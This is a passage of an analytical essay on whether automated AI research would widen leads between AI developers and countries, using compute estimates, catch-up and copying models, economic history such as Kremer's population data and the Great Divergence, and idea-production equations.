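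| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | OpenAI's computing power relative to this | OpenAI's eventual software ratio at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 2.8 | 65 |

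The top three companies differ modestly in computing power, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either may have been ahead. If r were 1.2, a company with Anthropic's computing power would need software about ten times as efficient as OpenAI's to stay ahead. If r were 2, its software would need to be about twice as efficient as OpenAI's.

These ratios are a rough guide to C, which includes only the computing power used for research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve customers. If SpaceXAI had used all of its chips for research, OpenAI would have had about 1.4 times as much computing power for research as SpaceXAI, instead of 2.8 times as much.

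Companies can also rent computing power from their rivals. Anthropic has agreed to rent a whole data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from SpaceXAI. Moving those chips from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's in the December 2025 figures would raise Anthropic's advantage from 1.9 to 4.7, not counting anything either company has built since.

The size of the United States' lead over China in AI computing power depends heavily on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that, since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) looks at ownership and estimates that five large American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's total, while all Chinese companies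 together own just over 5 per cent. This second estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include both and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About a million of these are rented abroad, which is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20 million, so even if the United States could use all the rest, its advantage would be about sixfold.

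Other estimates of the American lead are both smaller and larger. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who puts the American share at 46 per cent and the Chinese at 21, though his "global computing capacity" probably includes much more than AI chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report on a study by the Institute for Progress in Washington, gives the United States a sixteenfold advantage in computing power for training AI.

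| Estimate | American advantage in computing power (also the eventual software ratio at r = 0.5) | Eventual software ratio at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of all kinds (Li) | 2.2 | 23 |
| Access, including smuggled and rented chips (ChinaTalk) | At most about 6 | About 1,400 |
| Location of AI chips (Epoch AI) | 7 | About 2,700 |
| Ownership of AI chips (Epoch AI) | 14 | About 38,000 |
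| Training (ServerNews) | 16 | About 66,000 |

The estimates of computing power differ by a factor of about seven. At r = 0.8 the formula raises that factor to the fourth power, so the predicted software ratios differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. These ratios are limits rather than forecasts. The actual ratio would approach them only after enormous progress, in a world where AI systems do all the research and nothing passes between the two countries. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, and names training on the outputs of larger models, including other companies' models, as a key reason for the small gap.

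The American advantage in computing power is also growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of new AI computing power at 60 to 63 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If the ratio of computing power keeps growing, the software ratio it leads to will grow too. At r = 0.8, each doubling of the computing ratio adds four doublings to the software ratio.

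The outcome also depends on whether the competitors are countries or companies. The American total is spread over several developers who repeat much of one another's work. If China pooled all the computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate, it would have 1.6 times as much as OpenAI, enough for an eventual software ratio of 6.7 in China's favour at r = 0.8. Pooling would be hard because many firms hold the chips, and ChinaTalk doubts that the part rented abroad would be usable for large training runs.

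### Automating research first

A leader can also gain by automating its research earlier, even if both competitors have the same resources. Suppose each company's software doubles every six months and the leader is six months ahead, so the capability ratio is 2. The leader then automates its research, which makes it four times faster, so its software doubles every month and a half. The follower continues at the old pace for six months, then automates and gets the same speed-up.

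| Months after the leader automates | Leader's level | Follower's level | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 32 | 2 | 16 |
| 7.5 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 128 | 8 | 16 |

During those six months the leader's software doubles four times and the follower's once, which multiplies the ratio by eight. After that the ratio stays at 16. Each company grows exponentially before and after its step, so the lead can become eight times as large without either company growing superexponentially.

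The follower automates when it reaches the level at which the leader did, so it stays six months behind throughout. The final ratio is the starting ratio raised to the power of the speed-up, here 2 to the fourth power, or 16, as in the earlier case where growth rates rose and then levelled off.

The lag also changes if the follower automates sooner or later than that. Every month of delay multiplies the ratio by 1.41. A follower that automates after three months ends up with a ratio of 5.7 and a lag of just under four months, while one that takes a year ends up with a ratio of 128 and a lag of ten and a half months.

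The ratio stays constant only if both get the same speed-up. If the follower has fewer chips and its research runs only three times faster, its software doubles six times a year while the leader's doubles eight times, and the ratio keeps growing fourfold every year.

Doubling times also stay constant only if research doesn't get harder faster than the AI workforce improves. With r below 1, both companies would slow down after automating, and the ratio would approach the limit set by their computing power. For two companies with equal computing power, that limit is 1, so the leader would gradually lose the advantage it gained by automating first.

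## How much copying does it take to stop a lead from widening?

The competitors so far have had to discover everything for themselves. A real follower can also copy the leader, which narrows the lead. Whether the lead shrinks overall depends on whether copying narrows it faster than it widens from growth that speeds up as the level of technology rises.

### The catch-up threshold

Let x be the logarithm of the capability ratio, ln(L/F). For small leads this is close to the proportional lead, so a leader who is 10 per cent ahead has an x of about 0.095. Suppose that copying alone would close a fixed share of x each year. That share is the catch-up rate, c. The follower's growth rate is then whatever its own research produces plus cx, and the ratio rule becomes

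dx/dt = g(L) − g(F) − cx

Write g for the leader's growth rate. Under dA/dt = kA^p, the follower's own research gives it a growth rate of g × e^(−(p−1)x), so

dx/dt = g(1 − e^(−(p−1)x)) − cx

When x is small, the expression in brackets is approximately (p−1)x. That leaves

dx/dt = ((p − 1)g − c)x

The lead widens if (p−1)g is greater than c and closes if (p−1)g is less than c. At p = 1, (p−1)g is zero, so any copying at all eventually closes the lead. Equivalently, the lead widens when the leader's doubling time is shorter than (p−1) times the time copying takes to halve the gap.

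If p = 1.3 and copying halves the gap every six months, c is about 1.39 a year. The lead starts to widen when the leader's growth rate passes 1.39/0.3, or about 4.6 a year, which means its technology doubles every 55 days. With p = 2, the threshold would be a doubling every six months, and with p = 1.1, every 18 days.

Whenever p is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising and must eventually pass the threshold, however large c is. But the lead may still be tiny when that happens. For small leads the equation has the solution

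x(t) = x₀ × (g/g₀) × e^(−ct)

where x₀ and g₀ are the starting values. The table follows a leader who begins 10 per cent ahead and doubles its level once a year at first, with p = 1.3 and c = 1.39. Its growth curve goes vertical at year 4.81.

| Year | Leader's doubling time | Leader's improvement since the start | Ratio without copying | Ratio with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | None | 1.10 | 1.10 |
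| 2 | 7 months | 6-fold | 1.18 | 1.010 |
| 4.09 (the threshold) | 55 days | 560-fold | 1.80 | 1.002 |
| 4.70 | 8 days | 300,000-fold | 16 | 1.006 |
| 4.80 | 11 hours | 4 billion-fold | 38,000 | 1.10 |

Copying has almost eliminated the lead by the time it starts to widen, and the leader's level has to double 32 times before the leader is 10 per cent ahead again. Forethought's rough guess was that AI software has room for about forty doublings. Fast copying could therefore keep a lead small through most of a software intelligence explosion, even though, under the formula, the lead eventually widens despite copying.

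If copying is slower and the gap halves only every two years, the threshold growth rate falls to about 1.2 a year. The lead dips to 8.5 per cent and is back to 10 per cent after the leader has improved just 43-fold.

Copying also limits leads that come from unequal resources. If the leader's growth rate exceeds the follower's by a constant amount d, and p is 1, the logarithmic gap stops growing when it reaches d/c. A difference of 0.23 a year produced a hundredfold lead in twenty years without copying, but would leave the leader only 18 per cent ahead if c were 1.39. If growth speeds up for a while and then levels off, the leader doesn't keep what it gained in the meantime, because copying continues to close the gap.

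### Three models of copying

The fixed catch-up rate is one assumption about how copying works, and economists have used several others. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, proposed two. They were trying to explain why better-educated American farmers took up new methods sooner, and they compared the technology in use with the best that anyone knew how to build.

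In their first model, the follower adopts each new technique after a fixed delay of D years, which education shortens. The ratio between leader and follower is then exp(gD), the same as for two isolated competitors with a constant time lag of D years. A follower that copies after six months is therefore no better off than one that does its own research and is six months behind.

Nelson and Phelps found it unreasonable that the delay should be the same however profitable the unused techniques were. In their second model, the speed of improvement is proportional to the gap:

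dF/dt = c(L − F)

A follower that falls further behind has more to copy, so it speeds up until it grows as fast as the frontier. The ratio of the frontier's level to the follower's then settles at 1 + g/c, where g is the frontier's growth rate and c is the fraction of the gap the follower copies per unit of time. The ratio stays above 1 as long as the frontier keeps growing, because this follower does no research of its own.

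*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2005) compares this model with a logistic one, in which copying may not be enough to stop the lead from widening. In the logistic model, copying adds c(1 − F/L) to the follower's growth rate. This is never more than c, however large the gap, perhaps because technology designed for an advanced economy is hard to use in a less advanced one. If the leader's own discoveries give it a growth advantage larger than c, the follower keeps falling further behind.

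The table gives the ratio at which a follower that only copies would settle. In the first two models the gap halves every six months (c = 1.39), and in the third the delay is six months.

| Frontier's doubling time | Proportional to the gap | Logistic | Fixed delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 8 months | 1.75 | 4 | 1.68 |
| 3 months | 3 | No limit | 4 |
| 1 month | 7 | No limit | 64 |

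At speeds like today's, the three models would be hard to tell apart. At one doubling a month they differ enormously, though in all three faster growth means a larger ratio. When catch-up is proportional to the gap, however, the follower's time lag falls from seven months at the slowest speed in the table to less than three months at the fastest.

Under the logistic model, whether a lead widens or shrinks can depend on its size. Suppose again that p is 1.3 and c is 1.39, but that the follower now also does its own research. When the leader's growth rate is 2 a year, the follower closes any lead smaller than about 43-fold, but a larger lead widens. At a growth rate of 3, the threshold falls to about 4.3-fold, and at 4.6 even the smallest lead widens. A follower that waits may therefore lose the ability to close a gap even if the gap stays the same size.

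The evidence for the logistic model comes from national economies. In an earlier draft, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compared 84 countries between 1960 and 1995 and estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind. This is weak confirmation, because the threshold was estimated from the same 35 years of data, and Benhabib and Spiegel say the comparison is not a formal test. But Xu (2000) found a similar minimum for technology brought in by American multinationals, which raised productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones, most of which had too little education to benefit.

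Howitt, in *Endogenous Growth and Cross-Country Income Differences*, gives another reason why copying might fail. In his model, every country has access to the world's ideas but needs its own research to turn them into working products. The equation is the same as in Nelson and Phelps's second model, except that the country's own rate of innovation replaces c. A country that does no research stagnates, even if it starts close to the frontier. For AI, this suggests that c may depend on how much computing power and how many good researchers a follower has. Cutting off its chips would then slow its copying as well as its own discoveries.

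### How AI techniques spread

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) lists some of the ways one AI developer's progress reaches another. Developers watch their competitors, exchange scientific results, reuse the same software, hire from the same pool of people, and sometimes have access to the same models.

Published research is the most obvious route for copying. Forethought gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose makers copied American training techniques and improved on them. A developer can also reveal a lot without publishing its methods. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it showed a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Forethought argues that the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A follower who knows an approach works can stop using computing power on the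 alternatives.

Followers can also learn from the models themselves. A customer who buys access to a model can collect its outputs and train another model on them, a technique known as distillation. Followers can't do this with the leader's best model if the leader keeps it for internal use. Open weights give followers more than outputs do, because anyone with enough chips can run the model on the day of its release. The weights don't reveal how the developer trained the model, so a follower who downloads them matches it at once but may not know how to improve on it.

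Much of a laboratory's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and they take it with them when they leave. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, recalls that Britain tried to keep the machinery of the early Industrial Revolution at home by law, but that spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints and expertise out anyway.

A country that steals a technology can still take years to catch up. As Kokotajlo points out, the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb. Stolen model weights would be usable much sooner than stolen bomb designs, but only by someone with the chips to run them. Sytsma argues from the case of DeepSeek that efficiency gains can close a gap in capability without closing the gap in how widely a country uses AI, and that they don't close the gap in infrastructure.

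These routes probably correspond to different models of copying. Publication looks most like a fixed delay. Distillation looks more like catch-up proportional to the gap, since a follower can learn more from a model that is further ahead of its own. An announcement helps only a follower that can do the research itself, as in Howitt's model. A single value of c probably can't describe all of these routes, and the slower routes matter less as growth speeds up.

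Copying also affects how fast everyone grows. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use, that measures how much further progress an improvement in AI generates after allowing for research getting harder. When this number is above 1, improvements build on themselves, which corresponds to p above 1. He shows that the number can be above 1 for a group of developers even if it is below 1 for each of them alone.

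Suppose two laboratories are equal, and each improvement at one generates 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Alone, each laboratory's progress would die down, because every improvement would generate less than one more. If both have an improvement, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 further improvements, so progress accelerates at both. If only one has it, that laboratory gets 0.7 and its rival gets 0.4, so the lead shrinks to 0.3 of its original size and continues to fade. A small lead would widen only if this difference were above 1. So if AI progress accelerates because laboratories share improvements, the acceleration does not necessarily widen anyone's lead.

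### Would automated research leak less?

In the worked example, the growth rate rose while c stayed the same. People disagree about whether that would happen if AI systems did the research.

Kokotajlo considers a future in which AI brings change like the Industrial Revolution's, but 10 to 100 times faster. He expects leaks and successful spying to increase only a little, because the same kinds of people will still be working in the same kinds of companies and governments. He also sees no reason why laboratories would face 10 to 100 times more pressure to make money by selling what they have, and some already go for years without a profit.

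To show how a lead could grow under these conditions, he imagines projects that discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard them. Each project can use all the published ideas plus its own hoard, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with, even if the rest of the world combined is discovering more.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, the ability to take over the world), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If 90 per cent of the leading project's new ideas come from public research that helps its competitor equally, its lead in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. A lead in time shrinks whenever outside help speeds up both competitors.

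The correction is right about the lead in time, but that may not be the lead that matters. One commenter asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas instead, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". He still thinks leaks and spying would speed up much less than the technology. He has since added that fewer and fewer people would know the important secrets once AI systems did the research. A spy can't get a job in a data centre where AI systems do all the work, and those systems could be much better than humans at keeping secrets and stopping cyberattacks.

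Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's article on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, agrees that spying and hacking would probably decline. He thinks they account for only a small part of diffusion, and that selling products and publishing results matter more. AI would make thinking abundant, but thinking is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labour, most of which are outside the country that leads in AI, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. In his example, an American system tells German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. The robots are then in Germany, where others can take them apart and study them.

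A government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose much revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could instead tell their AI systems not to help foreigners copy anything. He says diffusion is the part of his article he is least sure about.

The two also disagree about how fast a follower could copy what it had obtained. Davidson sees no reason why AI would speed up invention a hundredfold but copying by less, since a copier starts with extra clues. Kokotajlo answers that this assumes the follower has comparable AI. Without it, he says, human engineers taking apart a product designed by superhuman systems would still work at human speed, and the product would be obsolete by the time they understood it. Davidson accepts that even a follower with six-month-old AI systems might be too slow if progress were fast enough.

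The catch-up model can express both positions. If c stays fixed while the growth rate rises, the leader eventually pulls away, as Kokotajlo expects. If copying speeds up in step with the leader's research, so that c = sg for some constant s, then

dx/dt = (p − 1 − s)gx

In this case, faster growth affects only how quickly the lead changes. The lead shrinks if s is larger than p−1 and widens if s is smaller. In the worked example, s started at 2, far above the p−1 value of 0.3, so the gap would keep closing as growth continued.

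The follower has to do its copying with its own AI systems, so it may be more realistic to tie c to the follower's growth rate. Suppose copying halves the gap every two of the follower's doubling times, and p is again 1.3. The follower then closes any lead smaller than about 24-fold and falls further behind if the lead is larger, regardless of how fast growth is. Davidson would be right about a close follower and Kokotajlo about a distant one. If copying halved the gap every half a doubling time, the follower could recover from a lead of up to about 27,000-fold.

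With these numbers, a fourfold change in the speed of copying moves the point of no return by a factor of more than a thousand. Neither Kokotajlo nor Davidson offers a measurement of that speed, so the dispute is hard to settle by argument. If there is such a point, a follower has good reason to act early. Sytsma concludes the same from his simulations, in which a follower gains much more by intervening while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later.

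## What happened to leads when economies accelerated?

Nobody has measured how fast a follower could copy automated research, but economic growth has accelerated before. Some followers could copy the leader, and others had no contact with it. In several cases the lead grew enormously, though it is harder to show that self-reinforcing growth was the cause.

### Population as a measure of technology

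The longest record of growth is the size of the world's population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains it with two assumptions. He takes from Thomas Malthus the idea that, before modern times, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, so a region's population shows how advanced its technology was. He also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that any number of people can use an invention. Doubling the population then doubles the growth rate of technology, and with it the growth rate of population. If N is the number of people,

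dN/dt = kN²

This is the growth equation with p = 2.

Kremer's population estimates run from one million BC to 1990 and broadly fit. Population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before farming, 0.037 per cent from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600, and 2 per cent in the 1960s. When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, he got values equivalent to a p between 1.9 and 2.4, though he warns against relying on them too much.

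The Malthusian assumption has held up fairly well. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries before industrialisation and found that those with better technology or land had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes.

### Regions that the sea separated

If growth works this way, populations with no contact should diverge, and Kremer found a natural experiment to test this. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea level and flooded the land connecting the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If these regions started with the same technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have pulled ahead.

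| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population in 1500 | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | Under 0.01 | None | 0 | Not given |

The Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. According to Kremer, the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

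The leads also grew as p = 2 predicts. With equal starting densities, the Old World would have begun with 2.2 times as many people as the Americas and 11 times as many as Australia. By 1500 it had 29 times as many as the Americas and about 2,000 times as many as Australia. Australia, by contrast, would have begun with about 110 times as many people as Tasmania and ended with between 40 and 170 times as many. Under Kremer's equation, both populations were too small to have come near the steep part of their growth curves.

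This is still a comparison of only five regions. Kremer calculates that four regions would fall into order of size by chance one time in 24, and five regions one time in 120. But this calculation treats size as unrelated to everything else that might matter. A larger landmass also tends to have more plants and animals that people can domesticate. Jared Diamond, whose article on Tasmania Kremer cites, later argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* that this was a main reason for Eurasia's lead. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether the Old World led because it had more inventors or because it had better crops.

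The fit is also weaker than the ranking suggests. The Americas were about six times as densely populated as the equation predicts. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer needs a value of k that implies the Old World's population was growing by 1.4 per cent a year at that time. His table gives 0.25 per cent for the world in the following century. He acknowledges that this k is higher than his regressions suggest, and blames some of the mismatch on poor estimates of the starting population.

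### What contact did

Kremer expects no link between a country's size and its growth where ideas can travel, even slowly. He notes that Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, because Belgians can use inventions from everywhere. Ancient Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea separated them around 5500 BC, until contact resumed and immigrants brought farming and later metalworking.

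Kremer's population figures for Europe and China allow a rough test of how much contact mattered. In 200 BC Europe had 26 million people and China had 42 million, a ratio of 1.6. If p = 2, the difference between the reciprocals of two isolated populations stays constant. An isolated Europe would therefore have had only about 57 million people in 1800, when China reached 330 million, and the ratio would have grown almost fourfold. Europe had 180 million, and the ratio was 1.8. This is consistent with trade and copying keeping the lead from widening, though Europe and China differed in more than technology and the early figures are rough.

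### Was growth hyperbolic before 1800?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that there was a long hyperbolic trend. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book, and he found archaeological data at least weakly at odds with hyperbolic growth. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a millennia-long trend.

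An error in the early data could account for the acceleration. Kremer estimates the world population at 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth was faster over those fifteen centuries than over the ten thousand years before. If the true number in the year 1 was 255 million, growth slowed from about 0.042 per cent a year in the earlier period to 0.034 per cent in the later one.

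In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the data for this period are mostly unreliable. He still preferred a model of continuous acceleration because the main alternative, separate exponential eras for hunting, farming and industry, needs more parameters and poorly fits the more reliable data since 1500.

David Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests for an exponent of p = 2, although any exponent above 1 makes growth hyperbolic. Roodman's estimate for world output since 10,000 BC is equivalent to p = 1.55. But he is open to the idea that growth accelerated in episodes, partly because his model, fitted to data up to 1700, gave output only about a 10 per cent chance of being as high as it was in 1820. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

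The disagreement affects how long a lead keeps widening. If the growth rate rises steadily with output, an isolated leader keeps pulling away. If it rises in a single step, the leader gains only until the follower takes the same step, as with the company that automated its research six months early.

### The Great Divergence

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain and opened a gap between industrial countries and the rest, known as the Great Divergence. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of world output rose from about 3 per cent in 1700 to 5 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870, then fell to 8 per cent by 1913, after the United States and Germany had also industrialised.

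Countries that did not industrialise fell much further behind. Income per person in Britain was roughly 5 times as high as in Mali in 1800 and is roughly 25 times as high today, after adjusting for prices. The 1800 ratio is a guess based on West African estimates, because Mali has no direct figures from before 1950. But it is consistent with Project Syndicate's *In Search of Convergence*, which puts the richest country's income in 1776 at about four times that of the poorest.

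*Divergence, Big Time* (Pritchett, 1997) estimates that between 1870 and 1990 the ratio between the richest and poorest countries' incomes grew about fivefold, and the absolute gap between the richest country and all the others grew about tenfold. Most poor countries have no income data for 1870, so Pritchett worked out the lowest incomes they could have had. Pritchett (1996) uses Ethiopia as an example. American income rose 4.5-fold between 1870 and 1960, so if Ethiopia's income in 1960 was less than 4.5 times the lowest plausible figure for 1870, Ethiopia must have grown more slowly than the United States. The method probably understates the divergence, because a country that started above the minimum grew less than the method assumes.

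These numbers are not evidence for increasing returns, because the leader was not accelerating. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. It argues that before about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more people and then more ideas. In its account, this loop broke after that because people had fewer children as they became richer. Pritchett's fivefold divergence therefore happened mostly while the leader was growing exponentially, and it required only a steady difference in growth rates of about 1.3 percentage points a year.

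A delay can have the same effect. Suppose two countries are stagnant, and one starts growing at 2 per cent a year eighty years before the other. By the time the second country starts, the ratio between them has grown almost fivefold, about as much as the ratio between Britain and Mali has grown since 1800.

### Late starters

Robert Lucas's *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century* (2000) models the whole period using such delays. Every country begins equally poor. One starts to industrialise and grows at a constant rate, and the others start at random later dates. Once a country starts, it catches up with the leader much as it would under the catch-up rate c.

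The table shows a version with fixed dates. The leader starts growing in 1800, at a continuous rate of 2 per cent a year. Each follower stagnates until it joins, then closes its logarithmic gap with the leader at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year.

| Year | Leader's income relative to follower joining in 1850 | Joining in 1900 | Joining in 1950 | Joining in 2000 | Average ratio (geometric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
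| 1800 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1850 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1900 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| 1950 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 20 | 20 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 1.02 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 55 | 3.5 |
| 2050 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

In Lucas's model, inequality first rises, because the leader moves away from countries that haven't started growing, and later falls as most of them join. The last to join have the most to copy and grow fastest. A country that joins in 1950 starts growing at 9.5 per cent a year. The leader's growth rate stays constant after 1800, so the model produces a great divergence without increasing returns.

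Lucas's model is weak because it leaves to chance when each country starts growing, whereas real countries differed in schooling, government, colonial rule and much else. Not every country that starts growing catches up, either. Dowrick and DeLong describe convergence as limited in both geography and time. Between the world wars, economies as different as Soviet Russia, colonial Ghana and Argentina showed signs of closing the gap, but they were exceptions. The schooling threshold that Benhabib and Spiegel estimated also suggests that some followers lacked something they needed to copy the leaders.

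### Convergence since the 1990s

For decades, the falling half of Lucas's curve was hard to find in the data. Only about a quarter of the countries that were poorer than the median in 1960 grew faster than the United States over the following decades.

In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021), Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian found that poorer countries had on average been growing faster than richer ones since the mid-1990s, though they were catching up slowly. They attribute this shift mainly to faster growth in the developing world. In *Converging to Convergence* (2021), Kremer, Willis and You date the shift to around 2000 and attribute it partly to slower growth in rich countries. They also found that poor countries' policies, institutions and education had become more like those of rich countries, which makes it difficult to say how much of the convergence came from copying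 technology.

Developing countries' catch-up with rich countries may not have lasted. The World Bank reported in January 2025 that, excluding China and India, developing countries' income per person had on average grown more slowly than rich countries' since 2014. But China and India have more than a third of the world's people, so whether the catch-up continued depends on whether one counts countries or people.

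Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries and found that the delay before a new technology reached poor countries had shrunk. The internet reached them roughly six years after it reached rich countries. But the gap in how heavily countries used a technology once they had it widened. An economy can therefore get new technologies only a few years late and still fall further behind in income.

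### Could AI cause a second divergence?

The Council of Economic Advisers raised this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a White House paper published in January 2026. The Council says the last 25 years brought a great convergence, then compares countries' AI investment, model performance and use of the technology. The United States leads on most measures, with China second and the European Union third.

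The American lead is largest in resources. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although the Council also cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. The United States had about 74 per cent of the computing power in a set of AI data centres, but that set covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total.

The lead in performance is much smaller. The Council cites a Microsoft report in which only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and Israel, the last of the seven, trailed the American frontier by 11 months. Use is spread more widely still. Middle-income countries accounted for half of generative AI use in 2024, but low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent.

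None of this shows that incomes are diverging. The Council compares what countries put into AI and how good their models are, but relies on other people's forecasts for the effect on growth. For the United States, these range from a 0.9 per cent to a 45 per cent rise in output over ten years. If no other country gained anything, America's lead would widen about a fifteenth as fast as in Pritchett's divergence under the lowest forecast, and almost three times as fast under the highest. The Council also mostly leaves out AI that could do all human work, the case where a feedback loop would matter most. It works for the president, whose policies take up the last part of the paper.

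The historical delays were far longer than 11 months, but AI is improving far faster than any economy has grown. If effective training compute doubles every three months, as Forethought estimates, a country 11 months behind has about a thirteenth as much as the leader. This could become an income gap like the one between Britain and Mali only if the leading economy put the better technology to use just as quickly. Steam power and electricity both took decades to spread, even within the countries that had them first.

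## Does AI research have increasing returns?

Economic history doesn't settle how much self-reinforcing growth contributed to past leads. Researchers can test for it more directly in AI by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Automated research can keep accelerating only if software improves faster than the effort behind it has to grow.

### How research effort becomes progress

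The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, A. On the right, I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant.

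As before, λ describes the effect of more researchers working at once, and β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. If β = 1, the same researchers produce half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, growth slows down. It stays constant only if the research input grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which requires

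λ × g(I) = β × g(A)

where g(I) and g(A) are the growth rates of input and efficiency. Rearranging gives g(A)/g(I) = λ/β, which is r, the returns to software research. When both quantities grow exponentially, r is therefore the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the input.

The equation also has a solution for inputs that grow irregularly:

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ × ∫ I^λ dt, taken from t₁ to t₂

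At λ = 1, the integral is the total research done between the two dates. After a lot of progress, the starting level hardly matters, and efficiency grows roughly in proportion to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β, so each doubling of cumulative research brings about r doublings of efficiency.

### When AI systems do the research

Now suppose that AI systems replace all the human researchers. The amount of research they do is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so I = CA. Putting CA in place of I and multiplying both sides by A gives

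dA/dt = θC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is Ord's equation for automated research, with θ in place of δ. With computing power fixed, p is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, and therefore when r is above 1. Since λ = rβ, the exponent can also be written as

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

The returns r determine whether growth speeds up or slows down, but how strongly it does so also depends on β.

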